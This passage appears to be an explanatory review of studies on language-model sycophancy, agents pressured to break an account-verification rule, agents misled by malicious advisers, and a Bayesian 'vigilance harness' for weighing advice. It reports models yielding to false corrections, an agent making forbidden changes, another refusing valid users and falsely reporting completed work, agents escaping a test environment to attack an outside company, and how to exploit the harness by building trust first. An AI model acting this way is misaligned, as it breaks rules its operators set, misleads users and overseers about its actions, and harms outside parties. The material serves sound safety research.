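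A liar who knows this rule can invent details, and an honest witness who only glanced into the bay has few to offer. Still, it helps to pay attention to the account instead of the person's manner. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* supports this, since participants who gave more weight to how likely a claim was were better at detecting lies. In the experiment about favorite courses, the students who could predict lies from the speaker's incentives also did far better than those who had to watch for them.

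### When a user contradicts a model

Language models face a similar choice when a user tells them that an answer is wrong. Many give in too easily, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Most tests count only how often a model abandons a right answer, so they have the flaw described above. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral.

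Researchers asked each model 1,860 questions about law, health, business, science and mathematics, four times each, and kept the questions where all four answers agreed. From these they chose up to 150 that the model had answered correctly and up to 150 that it had answered wrongly. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

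The user's wording was the same in both cases and never included an argument. The user simply disagreed, claimed to be an expert, repeated the answer or named a textbook. Every kind of pressure changed more answers than a control condition in which the user only asked the model to double-check.

The table shows the shares of right and wrong corrections that each model accepted. In some of the plain disagreements, the user also claimed to be a student, a manager or a regulator.

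| Model | Plain disagreement: right / wrong | d′ | With a textbook: right / wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 40% / 3% | 1.63 | 70% / 14% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46% / 4% | 1.64 | 67% / 14% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83% / 53% | 0.89 | 86% / 78% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% / 56% | 0.85 | 91% / 81% | 0.44 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 90% / 74% | 0.62 | 86% / 74% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% / 55% | 0.68 | 93% / 97% | −0.45 |
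| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | – | 98% / 96% | – |

Llama accepted nearly all corrections, right or wrong, so its rates are too close to 100% for a meaningful d′. Among the others, the GPT-6 models accepted the fewest wrong corrections, but also the fewest right ones. Their d′ shows that they were not only reluctant to accept corrections but also able to tell right ones from wrong ones.

Weaker models may be right to give way more easily when users object. GPT-6 Luna was right on 90% of the questions it answered consistently, and Ministral 3B on 47%. If users objected to right and wrong answers equally often, only one in ten objections to Luna would be justified, compared with about half of those to Ministral 3B. This reasoning does not justify how often DeepSeek gave way. It was right on 88% of the questions it answered consistently, yet it gave up more than half of its right answers when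 a user merely disagreed.

These d′ values aren't comparable with the 0.23 for people. The models could work through the question again, whereas people in the lie-detection experiments usually had no way to check what the speaker said. Basta and colleagues also point out that a model's right and wrong answers come from different questions, which may differ in difficulty. A model may give up a wrong answer because the question is hard and its conviction was already low, without recognizing that the user is right.

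### Citations that the model cannot check

Five of the seven models were more likely to accept a correction that named a textbook than one that only expressed disagreement. Naming a textbook also made four of them, DeepSeek and the three Ministral models, worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones.

Accepting an answer more readily when the user names a book is not obviously a mistake. Right and wrong users named a book equally often in this experiment, so naming one didn't indicate who was right, but a model had no way to detect that. In ordinary life, someone who has looked a thing up is probably right more often than someone who hasn't.

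The loss of the ability to tell right corrections from wrong ones is harder to defend, because the books contained a clue. When the user was right, the book was real and well known, such as *Gray's Anatomy for Students*, but when the user was wrong, Basta and colleagues had invented both the book and its author. A model that knew the real textbooks could have used this to do better than when the user simply disagreed. DeepSeek accepted slightly more of the wrong corrections than of the right ones, though that gap could be due to chance.

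Four people rated how much pressure each statement put on the listener. Only Ministral 14B gave way more often as the rating rose, while the GPT-6 models gave way less often. When the user increased the pressure over several turns, nearly all models were most likely to give way on the first turn.

Asking a model afterwards why it changed its answer is only a partial check. Most models usually credited the user's message, but after giving up a right answer, Ministral 8B denied the user's influence in about 30% of cases. (Human coders often disagreed about how to classify these explanations, so the figure is rough.)

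### From answers to actions

In a second test, each model worked as a customer-support agent that could change the email address on an account. Its instructions allowed the change only if a system message reported that the user had entered a valid code. Users without a valid code claimed authority, cited sources, said that others agreed with them, or kept asking.

Five of the seven models never made the change without a valid code, in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the requests that had one. One of the five was Llama, which had accepted nearly every wrong correction in the first test. Basta and colleagues conclude that giving way on answers doesn't predict breaking a rule, at least for the stronger models.

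However, the two tests differ in more than whether they measure answers or actions. In the second, a rule and a trustworthy message settled the matter, so the model didn't need to weigh the user's word. The result may show that models resist pressure well when they have something reliable to check, but it is weak evidence of how they act when they don't. All the conversations also followed one type of scenario.

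Even here, the smallest models failed. In the scenarios that Ministral 3B could handle without pressure, it changed the address without a valid code in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the rule, but it refused half of the users who had a valid code and falsely told another fifth of them that it had changed the address. A count of forbidden changes would miss these false claims, but comparing what the agent said with the account records would reveal them, much as re-grading exposed false claims of success.

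### Why demanding evidence mostly made models more stubborn

Basta and colleagues then tried to improve three of the models by instructing them to treat insistence, status or the agreement of others as a reason to re-check an answer but not to change it. The models were to change an answer only for an argument or fact that held up, and to ask for a reason if the user gave none.

The table shows what happened when the user claimed to be an expert.

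| Model | Accepts right corrections, before → after | Accepts wrong corrections, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% → 32% | 7% → 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% → 38% | 97% → 11% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 88% → 87% | 62% → 78% |

With the instruction, Luna and Llama both did better in the last column, but Luna also rejected about half of the right corrections it had previously accepted. Its c rose from 0.60 to 1.40, while its d′ showed no reliable change overall and fell under plain disagreement. Only Llama got better at telling right corrections from wrong ones. Its gain was clearest with citations, and part of that gain may only reflect that Llama had accepted almost everything before.

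The design of the experiment explains much of this. The simulated user never gave a reason, even when the user was right, and didn't answer when the model asked for one. The model could therefore tell right corrections from wrong ones only by re-checking for itself. An instruction to demand evidence can only make the model harder to persuade, whether the user is right or wrong, because it doesn't make the model better at law or mathematics. Real users who are right can often explain why, so the instruction might work better in practice.

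Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often users' corrections are wrong. The instruction led Luna to accept 6 fewer of every 100 wrong corrections from supposed experts, but also to reject 29 more of every 100 right ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the instruction does more good than harm only when wrong corrections are at least about five times as common as right ones. Wrong corrections could be that common for a model that is right nine times out of ten.

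### Advisers who help and advisers who mislead

Agents also take advice from one another, and a claim of authority from another agent can be just as hard to check. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't attack an outside company. Another then wrote "GO" on the agents' shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and ran the attack.

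Robinson and colleagues tested six models with an adviser that knew the best action at every step. The adviser was another model, GPT-5, with instructions either to help the agent or to lead it astray. The agents faced 24 problems of three kinds:

- In four, they had to find a safe download of a video game among real websites, some of which carried viruses.
- In ten, they had to pick the best of four online listings for the same item, one of which was a real scam.
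- In ten, they had to choose which of four proposed changes to a program would fix a security flaw.

| Task | No adviser | Good adviser | Malicious adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 79% | 83% | 29% |
| Listings | 68% | 92% | 22% |
| Program changes | 67% | 98% | 41% |
| Average | 71% | 91% | 31% |

Good advice raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. Models that did better without an adviser weren't reliably better at resisting a malicious one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved three-quarters of the website problems alone and none with the malicious adviser.

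When Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), the agents gave the malicious adviser's choices an average of −0.47 and the good adviser's choices 0.54. Every model rated the good adviser's choices higher. The researchers conclude that the agents could judge the advice but trusted their advisers too much.

That reading is reasonable, but it relies on averages, and an agent may rate most bad advice correctly and still misjudge the cases where it goes wrong. On the website problems, even the best actions scored only 0.05 on average. The finding shows that agents can tell good advice from bad when asked to rate it. Asking also makes the agent stop and evaluate the action, which it may not do otherwise.

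### The vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues use that ability in a "vigilance harness", a program that decides for the agent whether to follow advice. It puts three separate questions to the model:

1. Which action does the adviser recommend?
2. How good is the situation that this action leads to, from −1 to 1? The model answers without seeing the adviser's words, so a persuasive argument can't sway it.
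3. What would you do? The model again answers without seeing the advice.

The harness then updates its trust in the adviser. Write t for the current trust, from 0 to 1, and v for the answer to the second question. The harness treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability of such a value from a good adviser and (1 − v)/2 as its probability from a malicious one. Bayes' rule gives

P(good adviser) = t(1 + v) / [t(1 + v) + (1 − t)(1 − v)]

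Trust then moves part of the way toward this figure:

new trust = t + α × |v| × [P(good adviser) − t]

The step size α was 0.5 in the experiments. If trust is 0.5 and the agent rates the advised action at −0.6, P(good adviser) is 0.2, and

new trust = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41

When the adviser and the agent prefer different actions, the harness follows the adviser only if trust exceeds the agent's success rate without advice. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, trust of 0.41 is too low to follow the adviser.

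The researchers compared the harness with a simple warning in the agent's instructions that the advice might be helpful or manipulative.

| Safeguard | Good adviser | Malicious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 31% |
| Warning | 76% | 49% |
| Harness | 74% | 67% |

The harness removed nearly all the damage from malicious advice, much more than the warning did, but it also removed most of the benefit of good advice. An agent that ignored all advice would succeed 71% of the time with either adviser, and an agent using the harness comes close to that.

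These averages imply that the harness is the best option only when advisers are good between about 61% and 68% of the time. Below that range, the agent would do better to ignore all advisers, and above it, the agent would do better with no safeguard. Within the range, the harness's advantage is about half a percentage point, which is far too small to measure with 24 problems.

Robinson and colleagues attribute the loss to the agents' high success rates, which leave less to gain from listening. The formula is another reason, because in the listing and program tasks the agent makes only one decision, so its trust can rise only once. Trust starts at 0.5, and one recommendation can raise it to 0.75 at most. Passing 0.7 requires a rating of about 0.9. The agents rated the right program change at 0.92 on average but the best listing at only 0.65, so good advice still raised success from 67% to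 83% on the program tasks but only from 68% to 72% on the listings.

Setting the agent's assumed success rate below its true rate makes the harness more likely to accept advice. At an assumed rate of 0.5, success rose slightly to 76% with a good adviser but fell to 53% with a malicious one. The instruction to demand evidence had the opposite effects, lowering success with a good adviser and raising it with a malicious one.

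### Blunders and malice get the same score

The harness has only two kinds of adviser, good and malicious. An honest adviser who misreads a listing and recommends a scam gets the same value, −0.6, as one who wants the agent to lose money, and trust falls to 0.41 in both cases. Advice the agent considers useless, with a value of 0, leaves trust unchanged.

The harness can't tell incompetence from deceit because it doesn't estimate an adviser's knowledge and intent separately, which the model of Shafto and colleagues does. The experiment couldn't reveal this weakness because every bad adviser in it was malicious and knew the right answer. In practice, an adviser who is honest but ignorant about listings may be excellent on program changes, while a malicious one is dangerous on both. Unlike BLADE, the harness also can't treat a consistent liar's advice as evidence for the opposite.

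The harness bases trust entirely on the agent's own ratings, so it is also least reliable where advice would be most useful. If the agent wrongly rates a good action as harmful, a good adviser loses trust for correct advice, just as reliable sources lost trust when they contradicted a listener's mistaken belief. Robinson and colleagues saw signs of this limit in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The agents were worse at recognizing harmful moves there, and the simple warning protected them better than the harness did.

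An adviser can also build up trust with good recommendations and then use it to get a harmful one followed. Three recommendations that the agent rates at 1 raise trust from 0.5 to 0.94. If the agent rates the fourth at −0.6, trust falls only to 0.89, which is still above the 0.7 threshold, so the harness follows advice that the agent has judged harmful. A rule against taking any action with a negative rating would prevent this, except when every available action looks bad.
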